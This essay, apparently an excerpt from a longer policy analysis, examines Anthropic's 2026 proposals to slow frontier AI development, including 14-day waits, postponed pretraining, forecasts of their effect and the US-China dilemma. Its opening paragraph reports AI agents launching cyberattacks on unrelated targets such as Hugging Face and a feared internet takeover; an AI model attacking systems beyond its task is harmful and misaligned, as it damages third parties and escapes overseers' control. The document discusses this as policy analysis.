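Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would support a pause in AI development, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries agreed "to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing a more limited step that could begin sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

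His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this cooperation is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

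The first step doesn't slow any company down, but it could supply the evidence that Appendix A lacks. Suppose evaluators inside every company raised the chance of obtaining strong evidence about a careful rival from 50% to 90%. If all four rivals were careful, Anthropic could then confirm it 66% of the time instead of 6%. This assumes the evaluators may share what they see, which companies will resist to protect their secrets.

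On 30 November Amodei went further. He proposed a law under which governments could block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models. A new model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve its successors for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. Parekh gives the fullest list of what Anthropic is already doing alone:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work.
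- It has postponed pretraining its next model, the main stage of training, from November until at least January.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.
- It has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

These are the kinds of steps that Appendix A left to the company's discretion. None of the scenarios appears to have required them, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted them. They show that "strongly consider pausing" can lead to an actual delay. They also weaken the claim that a company can't slow down alone without losing too much. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A share price is weak evidence of who will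 have the best model next year, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to ruin the company.

How much the steps achieve is uncertain. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, projects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the postponed pretraining alone delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate, and his figures for the waiting periods are larger.

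| Waiting period | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from a model with very wide uncertainty and are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and likes it as practice. Olle Häggström is much harsher. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and in his view Amodei now proposes slowing to about 85 when the driver should stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of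 Claude might be enough to reach the dangerous point, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

The voluntary steps are also easy to reverse. Amodei describes them as experiments that he hopes to formalise over time. None of them is in version 3.4 of the policy, so the company could stop observing the 14-day wait without amending the policy or showing that a rival had behaved badly.

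### Would only an international agreement do?

Lifland's main objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so a slowdown confined to American companies would use up the country's lead before the work was done.

In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. According to Parekh, he also thinks that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A two-year slowdown at home would therefore put them behind unless China slowed too. Partly for this reason, Amodei wants tighter controls on exports to China, and his plan also includes talks with authoritarian governments. On these estimates, American companies could not keep their lead through a slowdown longer than a year without an agreement with China or very effective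 export controls.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of an international deal is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate one. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He and Anthropic agree that other countries' conduct matters, but they differ over the default. Under Lifland's plan, development stops until there is evidence that the rival won't cooperate, whereas under Appendix A it continues until there is evidence that the rivals are careful or far behind.

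At worst, Lifland's default could let a government that only pretends to negotiate take the lead, and Anthropic's could keep every company going even though all of them would have stopped had they known what the others were prepared to do. The second outcome seems more likely while companies can't check on one another, and evaluators, hotlines and treaties could all reduce that risk.

Another question is who should choose the default. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei's first essay, doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's proposed law partly addresses this concern because it would let a public agency block models and lengthen the waiting period. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI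 should surpass human intelligence. No law like the one Amodei proposed exists yet, so the companies still choose the default.

Anthropic will soon have to decide again. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It has also postponed its next model until at least that month, and has said it could extend the delay if the model's safety and security have not improved enough by then.
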